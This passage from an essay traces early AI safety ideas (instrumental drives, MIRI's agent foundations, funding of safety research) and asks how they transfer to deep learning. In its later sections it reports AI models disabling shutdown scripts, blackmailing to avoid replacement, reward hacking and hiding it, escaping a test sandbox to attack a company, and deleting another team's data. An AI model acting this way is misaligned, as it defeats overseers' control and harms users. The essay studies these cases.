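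In 2008 Yudkowsky addressed the choice of paradigm in a series of blog posts, including "Logical or Connectionist AI?" (November 17), where "connectionist" means based on neural networks. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* (MinibearRex, 2012), he argued that these are only two of many possible designs. He complained that people still promoted neural networks as revolutionary after 30 years without real AI, though he added that this record did not prove anything in particular. In another early text, he said he was instinctively suspicious of proposals to solve a problem with a neural net, because people who really understood the problem wouldn't need one.

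Yudkowsky was unenthusiastic about neural networks, but he was not betting on expert systems either. He seems to have hoped for a design that its makers understood. That was partly a forecast and partly a view about which designs could be safe. These are different, because someone can think that only an understandable AI would be safe and still expect companies to build one that they don't understand. Burden notes that Yudkowsky later called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete.

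### Drives, paperclips and copied brains

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently powerful AI systems of any design, including neural networks and expert systems, would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and resist changes to their goals.

A machine whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible would try to keep running and to keep that goal, even if nobody had programmed it to do either. If it expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off, it will prefer plans that keep it running. If its owner offers to make it love checkers instead, and it predicts that it would then win only 50 more games of chess, it will refuse because it judges the offer by its current goal.

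Omohundro's argument applies to machines that can predict what will happen to them, rank possible futures by one lasting goal, and act on that ranking. It applies whether the machine uses symbols or learned weights. MYCIN had an explicit goal but none of the drives Omohundro described, because none of its rules concerned MYCIN or its future.

Nick Bostrom used a similar agent in his best-known example, in which a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole Earth into a paperclip factory. Burden also describes a version whose goal is only to make one million paperclips and then shut down safely. The machine makes them but can never be certain that it counted correctly. Each recount slightly raises the probability of success, so it converts the planet into equipment for counting paperclips.

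The machine keeps recounting its paperclips because it maximises the probability of success, not because it reasons symbolically. A neural network that really did maximise that probability would keep counting too. Weld and Etzioni's symbolic planner would stop after the millionth paperclip, because it accepts any plan that reaches the goal and satisfies its constraints. Weld and Etzioni chose this rule partly because a planner that looks for the best plan may have to examine every plan.

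Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared eight ways of giving a machine values, including reinforcement learning and having the machine infer values from evidence. Bostrom considered it hopeless to write out complex human values by hand. The book also covered several routes to superintelligence, including whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a particular brain.

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had studied that route in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Engineers would scan a brain in fine detail, use software to turn the images into a model of its cells and connections, and run the model on a powerful computer. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks, and the copy would inherit the original person's goals. The roadmap mainly examined what emulation would require and did not predict that it would come first. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom warned that research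 on emulation might instead lead to machines that used some of the brain's methods without copying anyone's values, which could be more dangerous.

### Agent foundations

In 2014 Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI set out a research agenda that became known as agent foundations. It covered how an ideal agent should model the world, make decisions, reason about mathematical claims it has not yet proved, and accept correction. It also covered how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does, a problem Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had analysed in 2013.

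Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a system of logic T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same policy. The agent can't check every future action in advance, because the successor is supposed to work out things that the agent can't. It therefore needs a general guarantee:

if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe

T cannot prove this guarantee. Suppose T can prove that some action is unsafe. If T could also prove the guarantee, it could prove that it will never prove the action safe. But a system that contains a contradiction can prove anything, including that the action is safe. So T would have proved that it contains no contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system capable of ordinary arithmetic can prove this about itself.

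The agent can avoid the problem by giving its successor a weaker system of logic, which T can prove sound. But the successor must give its own successor an even weaker one. An agent that starts with ten levels of logic has none left after ten successors, whereas a self-improving AI is supposed to become more capable with each generation.

This was an idealisation, since nobody expected companies to build AI that acted only on formal proofs. Engineers normally trust a new system because it passed many tests, not because they proved that all its actions would be safe. MIRI replied in a 2015 post that tests are essential but not sufficient for machines smarter than people. It cited a 2002 study by Bird and Layzell, who used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits worked as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby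 computer. Testing it in a simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed the problem.

Burden describes another problem, from work by Soares and colleagues, that involves a shutdown button. Suppose a machine can follow a safe plan worth 7 points or take a gamble that gives 10 or 0 with equal chances. If shutdown is worth nothing, the machine will try to stop people from pressing the button. If shutdown is worth 20, the machine will try to make them press it. Setting the value at 5, the average value of the gamble, doesn't make the machine indifferent either, because it can take the gamble and force a shutdown whenever it loses. That strategy is worth (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5 points on average, which is more than the safe plan. The problem arises for any machine that maximises expected points, however it is built.

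### MIRI's defence of idealised models

MIRI chose its problems by asking what researchers still couldn't solve if the challenge were much simpler. In a 2015 post, it imagined programming a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, and argued that nobody would know how to write the program even with that much computing power.

People know in principle how to handle a simpler case, in which a computer seeks a high score from a box. The computer can try every possible hypothesis about how the box works, discard those that do not fit the evidence, and choose the actions that the rest predict will score best. It never has to look inside a hypothesis. But if it can open the box, its best plan will probably be to tamper with the score. To pursue diamonds rather than a score, it needs a model of the world in which it can find the carbon atoms and count those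 bonded to four other carbon atoms. It must also keep the same goal after discovering that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

MIRI did not expect anyone to run such a program. It compared its work with Claude Shannon's 1950 description of a perfect chess program, which no real computer could have run to the end of the game. But Shannon's work gave programmers the idea of searching a tree of possible moves, and decades later Deep Blue used a practical version to beat the world champion. Probability theory likewise helps with many AI designs. On this view, solutions to the problems MIRI studied would help make AI safer regardless of its architecture.

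This defence answers the charge that MIRI forecast the wrong machine. MIRI's 2015 post mentions researchers who improve deep neural networks without knowing why they work. But the chess example helps MIRI less than it seems to. Shannon's ideal player and Deep Blue both searched through moves, so the theory described part of how the real program worked. MIRI's ideal agent models the world, predicts the results of its actions, ranks the outcomes by a goal and chooses the best. For MIRI's theory to be as useful as Shannon's, real systems would need something that does each of these things.

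MIRI also made two narrower assumptions. It set brain emulation aside because it expected someone to extract the brain's methods and use them in ordinary software first. And it thought any highly reliable AI would need at least some components built from the ground up to be safe and transparent. This second assumption is about what safe AI would require, so it could be true even if nobody builds AI that way.

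### Drexler's objection

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, criticises studies of advanced AI for typically treating it as the mind of a rational agent. That model began as an idealised account of human decision makers. Safety researchers who used it were assuming something about the structure of AI, even if they took no position on symbols and neural networks.

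Drexler's alternative is a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task. A translation system, for example, might contain more knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology than any person has, and still not need to make plans about the future of the world. Other services could do AI research, so AI could improve quickly without any single system rewriting itself. Even if each service behaved like a rational agent, the collection would not have to pursue one overall goal.

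This is a good objection to treating Omohundro's drives as a consequence of intelligence alone. As Burden points out, people are not obviously utility maximisers either. But Drexler's argument also includes a forecast that self-rewriting agents would offer no compelling advantage over services, and he acknowledged that services could make dangerous agents easier to build. If companies decide that one agent with a broad goal is cheaper or more useful than many limited services, the older models become relevant again. That choice depends on customers and competition as well as on how intelligence works.

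Overall, the texts do not fit the claim that early safety thinkers expected symbolic AI. The work that relied most on readable rules was about existing programs, while the forecasts ranged from neural networks to copied brains. From about 2000, safety thinkers more often assumed a single agent with a lasting goal, which could in principle be either a symbolic program or a neural network.

| Text | Where the goals come from | Can people read the reasoning? | Does it rewrite itself? | Forecast or idealisation? |
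|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1960 | people set the purpose and the machine learns a strategy | perhaps, but too slowly to intervene | it improves its own strategy | extrapolation from existing programs |
| Good, 1965 | teaching by reinforcement | only partly | it designs better successors | tentative forecast |
| Davis, 1979, and Suwa and colleagues, 1982 | programmers and specialists write the task and rules | yes, and the methods require it | no | neither: existing programs |
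| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | people write the goals and constraints | yes | no | borrowed planning methods, in a simplified world |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | a designed goal system, with partly learned content | its makers should understand the design | yes | forecast of self-improvement, with a proposed design |
| Omohundro, 2008 | any source, if the goal lasts | left open | yes | idealised agent, used to forecast behaviour |
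| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | a copied person | not easily | not assumed | study of what emulation would require |
| Bostrom, 2014 | eight methods compared | left open | yes, in the main scenarios | several possible routes and an idealised agent |
| MIRI, 2014–15 | a very simple goal, such as making diamond | yes, at least in part | yes, in the successor problem | idealisation |
| Drexler, 2019 | developers set limited tasks | not necessarily inside each service | no, separate services improve AI | forecast and recommendation |

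## Whether funding shaped those assumptions

Premise 2 is that safety thinkers pictured future AI as they did because of which work got funded. This could have happened in three ways. Donors could have paid for safety work that assumed one kind of AI and turned down work that assumed another. Funders of AI development could have influenced safety researchers indirectly, because the methods they paid for filled the textbooks. Their grants could also have determined what young researchers learned to do, and those who later moved into safety would have brought that training with them.

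Each route would leave different evidence. If donors steered safety researchers, the researchers' assumptions should have changed soon after the funding did. If the influence came through textbooks, the assumptions should have changed later, perhaps ten or twenty years after the funding. If researchers' training mattered most, those with different backgrounds should have made different assumptions at the same time.

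### Donors to the early institutes

In the first years, there were hardly any donors who could have shaped those assumptions. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page, Yudkowsky published his first design for a superhuman AI in 1998, two years before he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute began accepting donations on April 8, 2001, and a nearly complete version of *Creating Friendly AI* came out ten days later, so donors other than the founders had little chance to influence it.

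Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched other people's donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and remained an important donor until 2015. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, not a very reliable source, puts the foundation's total at a little over $1.6 million. In December 2010 Jaan Tallinn, who helped to develop Skype, and Edwin Evans offered to match another $125,000 in donations. Timelines reports that several of the larger donors first came across the institute through a Harry Potter story that Yudkowsky began publishing online in 2010. They liked his way of thinking and had not paid him to develop it.

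The best-known donors listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* made their money from online payments, internet telephony and cryptocurrency, so they had no obvious stake in symbolic AI. Some donors did have a stake in deep learning. Fortune (2020) traces the worries about AI of Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to their early investments in DeepMind, a London AI company that Google later bought. Both men gave money to the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005, and Tallinn also supported MIRI. Neither institute specialised in neural networks, so even these donors did not push DeepMind's methods on the people they funded.

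The Singularity Institute did once pay for an AI system, the open-source project OpenCog. It helped to start the project in 2008, when a Google programme paid for 11 summer interns to work on it. By 2010 the institute had lost interest, and OpenCog's leader had stepped down as the institute's research director. The sums were small, but the institute moved away from OpenCog even though outside money was available for it.

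However, donors can influence a field without changing anyone's mind. By choosing to fund Yudkowsky's institute, they helped the idea of AI as a single agent with a lasting goal survive, while people with other ideas and no funding may have left little trace. The donations did not create this idea, but they probably made it more prominent.

### What a broad call attracted in 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that Tallinn had co-founded, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind. Musk then gave $10 million for such research. In the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he says he was agreeing with "all these leading AI researchers". By the tests for herding, he was following expert opinion rather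 than other donors' money.

Nearly 300 teams applied, asking for about $100 million in total, according to Krakovna's *AI Risk Why and How*. The institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 of this and described the programme as the first to offer grants specifically for mainstream academic work on AI safety.

The call did not specify an architecture. It covered research on how to prove that a system meets its formal requirements, make sure those requirements are the right ones, keep the system secure and control it, as well as work on law, economics and education. In a research guide for applicants, the Future of Life Institute thanked Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda, so in this case ideas were passing from safety researchers to a funder.

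The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* summarizes 34 of the projects. They are grouped below by the kind of AI each one studied.

| Kind of AI | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 2 | predicting when an image-recognition network will be wrong |
| A neural network model of the brain | 1 | whether a brain-like system's motives drift as it learns |
| Machine learning in general | 4 | noticing when conditions no longer match the training data |
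| Planning, reinforcement learning and learning of preferences | 4 | inferring what people want from choices that are often irrational |
| Logic, proof, probabilistic reasoning and other explicit methods | 7 | proving that a program updates its beliefs correctly |
| No particular kind | 16 | legal liability, tax policy, forecasts |

A few placements are debatable. For example, MIRI's own grant, for toy models and formal foundations, is in the row for logic and proof but could go in the last row.

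Only three of the 34 projects were mainly about neural networks, nearly three years after the ImageNet result. One of them, by Fuxin Li, started from the finding that changes to an image too small for people to see could sharply raise a network's error rate. Li wanted the network to estimate its own confidence, so that a robot could avoid a dangerous manoeuvre when the estimate was low. Li's recommended grant was $121,642, less than 2 percent of the programme (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Fuxin Li*). Percy Liang's project on detecting failures in machine learning in general received about twice as much, $255,160 (Future of Life Institute, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*).

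There should have been far more deep learning on this list if safety researchers had chosen their topics by where the money was in AI. Open Philanthropy noticed the shortage and suggested a reason. On reviewers' advice, the organisers had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy never had the chance to ask them why. But if small budgets put them off, then, contrary to what Premise 2 predicts, the deep learning boom was for a time holding back safety work on deep learning, because the people with the best-funded research had the least reason to apply.

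The list fits somewhat better with the idea that researchers' training matters. Many applicants proposed to apply their existing work to safety. Experts in software verification proposed to prove AI programs correct, and economists proposed to design rules for markets of AI systems. Daniel Weld, who had written in 1994 about planners that avoid harm, was again working on planners that avoid harmful side effects.

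The programme also funded researchers who disagreed with one another. It supported both MIRI and a Swiss laboratory that objected in its proposal that mathematical proofs about self-improving AI run into paradoxes and rest on unrealistic assumptions. The Swiss group wanted to study systems that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that experience supports. In another project, Owen Cotton-Barratt assumed that superintelligent AI would not have today's architectures and set out to calculate how safety funders should therefore divide their money. Open Philanthropy welcomed this breadth because it thought nobody could yet know which directions would prove useful.

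The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom's policy centre, run jointly by Oxford and Cambridge. It came a year after *Superintelligence* was published, so it can't have influenced the book.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered funding MIRI, which then had a budget of about $2 million a year. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, and all five were about agent foundations. Four technical advisers helped review them: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight academics, and Daniel Dewey, a member of its staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

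With one clear exception, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) within 20 years.

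MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they did not have time for enough discussion. This makes the poor reviews somewhat weaker evidence against its work, though the same prediction could be used to dismiss poor reviews of research that had no value.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It made a grant at all partly because it doubted its own judgement and partly because MIRI's approach was so unlike that of other safety researchers, which is nearly the opposite of herding. MIRI (2016) announced that the grant would support both agent foundations and a new machine learning agenda.

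A year later, Open Philanthropy raised its support to $3.75 million over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction". Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet worked out. No computer can calculate the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, but a sensible reasoner would give a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. MIRI's method treats these probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical claims. It adjusts the prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

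Open Philanthropy remained sceptical because of the balance of opinion among its advisers. One favourable review is weak evidence for a grant of that size, but Open Philanthropy claimed only that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. Enthusiasm from one well-qualified reviewer supports that claim better than it would support a claim that the research will probably succeed.

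Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records another $2.65 million, an amount based on a committee's combined judgements. In 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years. According to MIRI (2020), this award and the rest of the 2019 grant would cover about 60 percent of its expected budget.

So MIRI's largest funder publicly doubted that its main research would help with deep learning, and then gave MIRI increasing amounts of money. Open Philanthropy did apply some pressure in 2016, when it warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support beyond two or three years without a stronger case for the research. MIRI announced its machine learning agenda in May of that year, before the grant. The agenda could have been an attempt to please a possible donor, but it could equally have been a response to the deep learning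 results that had impressed others.

### Does the timing fit?

Symbolic AI had lost its large sponsors about a decade before *Creating Friendly AI* appeared in 2001, so funding at the time does not explain the paper's picture of AI.

The timing after 2012 also counts against the idea that funding shaped MIRI's assumptions. MIRI held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012, within weeks of the ImageNet result. In April 2013 it announced that it would concentrate on mathematical research, just as companies were starting to spend heavily on deep learning. Three years later Open Philanthropy found only one person on MIRI's staff, the recently hired Jessica Taylor, with much hands-on experience of machine learning. If donors or fashion had been setting MIRI's assumptions, those assumptions should have changed much sooner.

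The slower route, through textbooks, is more plausible. Burden notes that safety research in the 2000s took up decision theory and Bayesian probability while the wider field of AI was moving towards models of rational agents that maximise expected value. The leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, presented the whole field as the design of rational agents. Safety research also influenced the textbook, whose third edition, in 2009, mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky.

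The textbook picture of AI as a rational agent may well have affected how safety researchers framed their problems, but that influence is hard to attribute to a funder's bet on one paradigm. The idea came from economics and statistics, and Russell and Norvig used it to describe logical, probabilistic and learning systems.

### Training, distrust and deliberate choice

Yudkowsky did not go to university, so no research grant paid for him to be trained in symbolic AI or anything else. In 2003 he hoped to attract "extremely bright programmers" to the Singularity Institute by writing a book about rationality. The project became a long series of blog posts and then, in 2009, the discussion site LessWrong, which the institute described as a key place for recruitment. People who enjoy long essays about probability and decision theory are more likely to want to work on those subjects. The institute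 therefore selected people who already liked its founder's approach, and AI funders played no part in that selection.

MIRI's turn to machine learning also suggests that backgrounds mattered. Taylor, the researcher with machine learning experience, was the new agenda's lead author. One case does not prove much, but this one is what the training explanation predicts.

Distrust of opaque systems would explain why MIRI did not change course after 2012. The success of neural networks should sway someone who doubted they would work, but it gives no reassurance to someone who objects that nobody understands them, and may worry that person more. Deliberate idealisation would also explain it, because a researcher asking what would still be difficult with unlimited computing power need not care which method is winning. MIRI held both views, so it is hard to tell which was more important, but either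 explains its behaviour better than funding does.

A shortage of money may have narrowed the field more than any donor's preferences did. Before 2015, a neural network researcher worried about safety had almost nowhere to apply for a grant, so safety work was left largely to people who would do it without one, either at an institute with a few rich supporters or from a post in philosophy. Premise 2 describes a different effect of funding.

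### The turn to machine learning in 2016

In June 2016 Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and Christiano, with John Schulman and Dan Mané, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their running example was a cleaning robot that learns from rewards. It might knock over a vase to clean faster, or cover up a mess so that its sensors no longer detect it. It might also try a wet mop on an electrical socket while exploring, or behave badly in a factory after training in an office. Researchers could study small versions of all these problems on existing systems, without first settling what superintelligence would look like.

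That November Christiano argued that a large share of safety research should go to "prosaic" AI, meaning human-level AI that companies might build by extending existing methods, with no new insight into how intelligence works. His reasons included that people could start the research immediately. He did not claim that AI would certainly arrive this way. As an example of the danger, he imagined using reinforcement learning to run an organisation for maximum profit. The system might make cheaper products, but it might also manipulate governments or extort money from the organisation's rivals.

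Results in deep learning came before this turn. Burden says that deep learning and Bostrom's book together drew talent and funding into safety, and that deep learning also gave researchers a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like, which encouraged experiments. Philanthropic funding mostly came later. Christiano received one of the 2015 grants, and Steinhardt received $88,050 for a summer programme for gifted school students, but Open Philanthropy's big spending on technical safety, including the $30 million for OpenAI, began in 2017.

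For company money, by contrast, the evidence for the recruitment route is good. The deep learning boom had created jobs in which people who knew neural networks could also work on safety. *Concrete Problems* had six authors, three of whom worked at Google and one at OpenAI. Musk, Thiel and others had launched OpenAI in December 2015 with $1 billion in donations (Fortune, 2015), more than a hundred times what the Future of Life Institute gave out that year. This recruitment did not necessarily mislead anyone, since the companies were themselves responding to strong results.

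The four authors who had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI also had an agenda of their own. Eight outside academics had helped judge how much progress MIRI was making, but the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff judged whether its research was relevant. The advisers' doubts about agent foundations may have been right, but they came from a small group who were choosing to work on machine learning themselves. Open Philanthropy also had an "intuition" that safety research works best in close contact with the latest machine learning, which would favour the leading companies.

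By 2022 this preference was explicit. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* describes $14.5 million in grants from a call for work on deep learning only, whereas the 2015 call had let applicants choose which kind of AI to study. Premise 2 therefore fits safety research since 2016 better than the early work, though by 2022 Open Philanthropy had ten years of deep learning results to justify its choice.

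## How much early safety work applies to deep learning

Premise 3 concerns transfer, and problems, concepts, theorems and methods can each transfer from one architecture to another. A problem transfers if the new systems have it too, and a concept transfers if it helps researchers notice or describe what those systems do. A theorem transfers if its assumptions are close enough to true for the new systems, and a method transfers if engineers can still use it, perhaps after adapting it. A builder who switches from timber to steel must still worry about wind, think in terms of load and tension, and use the same equations for balancing forces, but no longer needs wooden pegs.

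Early work can also match later systems without having influenced anyone. If engineers discover a behaviour without having read the writer who predicted it, the predicted problem does occur in later systems, but the prediction may have had no effect on their work.

### Resistance to shutdown

Omohundro argued informally in 2008 that a machine with a lasting goal would try to keep running. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell turned the question into a small mathematical model, the off-switch game. A robot has a plan. It can carry the plan out, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Say the plan is worth 10 points if it is good and −10 if it is bad, the robot thinks it is good with probability p, and the person decides wrongly with probability e. On average:

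acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Waiting is better than acting if e is smaller than 1 − p, that is, if the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong. If the person is wrong one time in ten, a robot that is 60 percent sure of its plan will wait, but one that is 95 percent sure will act.

A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to accept correction. MIRI objected that this reason disappears once the machine has learned all it can from people, even if it has learned the wrong thing.

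Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related result in 2019. Suppose shutdown leads to one final outcome, while staying on leaves three others open. If a goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, staying on is best for three goals out of four. The theorems cover machines that act perfectly on goals drawn more or less at random. Language models don't act perfectly, and their tendencies come from human writing and further training, not a random draw.

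In tests since 2025, researchers have given language models a series of tasks and let them find out that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models disabled the shutdown script, sometimes despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. In other tests, models sometimes resorted to blackmail after reading in a fictional company's emails that the company was about to replace them.

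This is roughly what Omohundro's argument predicts, since an agent that is off can't finish its tasks. But the shutdown tests gave the models conflicting instructions, and most of the resistance went away when researchers stated plainly that the shutdown took priority. That could mean the models had misread their instructions, or that the new wording had given them a different goal. In either case, the off-switch game was no help, because it needs a machine that keeps explicit probabilities about how good its plans are.

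### From wireheading to reward hacking

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would keep pressing a lever that sent current through an electrode in their brains. AI researchers later used the word "wireheading" for a machine taking control of its own reward signal. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed ideal agents that could use a "delusion box" to alter what they observed of the world, and argued that an agent seeking reward would use it to give itself the maximum reward.

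An agent can also exploit a badly chosen score without tampering with the signal. In 2016 OpenAI trained a neural network to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The network steered the boat in circles around a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, even though the boat kept crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

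Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 how hard it is to rule out harmful loopholes in a programmer's score. Suppose three behaviours are really worth 10, 6 and 0, and the score gives them 10, 3 and 0, which is the right order. An agent that tosses a coin between the best and the worst averages 5 on both scales. If it switches to this gamble from the middle behaviour, its score rises from 3 to 5 while the real value falls from 6 to 5. When an agent can mix behaviours freely, the only safe scores are those that rank every mixture correctly or rate them all the same. The proof is about behaviour, so it applies to neural networks too, but it shows only that a harmful loophole exists, not that training will find it.

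Training often does produce agents that exploit loopholes. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers reward hacking, the company's term for agents cheating to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent. Differences of a few points mean little, but chance is very unlikely to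 explain the gap between the top and bottom of the list.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the institute tested cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the testing software for leaked answers.

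An incident the same month looks even more like the early stories. OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal writes that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. In August Anthropic published evidence that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously in other ways.

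Badly specified goals are the clearest example of an early problem that carried over to deep learning. But the early work on wireheading helped little in getting from 60 percent to 1 percent. One proposal had an agent judge each plan by the agent's current goal instead of the reward it would later receive, which assumes that a programmer can find that goal.

### Side effects

Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Weld and Etzioni opened their 1994 paper with almost the same accident. Their remedy compared the world with its starting state, which worked because they assumed that only the agent would change it.

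Later researchers dropped that assumption and ran into problems. In a 2018 example by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. A robot that tries to keep everything as it was at the start will take the sushi away before the customer can eat it. Comparing the world with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing causes a different problem. Suppose the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so after collecting its reward the robot puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compared each action with doing nothing at that moment.

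Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli built on this in 2019 with a penalty for gaining or losing the ability to do other things:

adjusted reward = reward − λ × (average change in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. Say a robot earns 10 points for a short route that breaks a vase and 9 for a longer one that changes nothing. Breaking the vase changes its prospects on three other goals by 8, 1 and 0, an average of 3. With λ at 2, the penalty is 2 × 3 = 6, which leaves the short route worth 4 points, so the robot takes the longer one. The other goals can even be random, because permanent damage makes many different goals harder to reach. In 2020 Turner and colleagues applied the penalty to neural networks in a fairly complex game, and it reduced the damage they did.

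So this method had already moved from symbolic planning to deep learning. But published accounts of how companies train their leading language models don't appear to include an impact penalty. One likely reason is that the agent would have to estimate how every command it might type would affect its ability to achieve many other goals. Whether deleting a file does harm also depends on facts that a general measure of change doesn't capture, such as who else needs the file. Developers instead limit what agents can access, ask people to approve risky steps, and write instructions such as "don't delete files you didn't create". Such instructions are roughly Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rule in plain English, but without the guarantee that the agent will obey them.

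Users still complain about side effects more often than about cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 43.4 percent of them as overeagerness, 17.2 percent as destructive actions and 6.0 percent as reward hacking. Some reports have several labels. Nobody has verified the reports, and users may notice a deleted folder more easily than a faked test result. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses a stricter standard and lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 cases, the agent both overstepped its task and took steps to hide what it was doing.

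### Learning what people want

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward, whereas their methods looked for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. There are always many such rewards. For example, if every outcome is worth zero, any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that made the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

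People's mistakes make it harder to infer their values from their behaviour. Someone on a diet who eats cake may want the cake more than the diet, or may have given in to temptation despite wanting the diet more. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to decide between such possibilities. A perfectly rational person with one set of wants behaves exactly like a perfectly irrational person with the opposite wants, and the two explanations are about equally simple. This limit applies to any system that infers values from behaviour alone, including a neural network, so developers need to assume something about how people go wrong.

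In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare instead of demonstrate. Their program showed a person two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A neural network then learned to give each clip a score that predicted the answers:

probability of preferring A = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the network predicts that the person will choose A 73 percent of the time. When its predictions are wrong, the network is adjusted to give different scores, and the agent is trained to get high scores. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. A backflip would have been hard to demonstrate or to define in a formula.

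OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size. Training on human preferences then became a standard step in making chatbots.

This is the best example of a method that transferred, and the link is documented, since Christiano and colleagues cited Ng and Russell and explained what they were changing. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey of the field, still covers cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in its chapter on learning from feedback. In that setup, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. But Ng and Russell were mainstream machine learning researchers, and safety was not their main reason for the work. Their method came to safety research from outside, so it is weaker evidence that early safety work proved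 useful.

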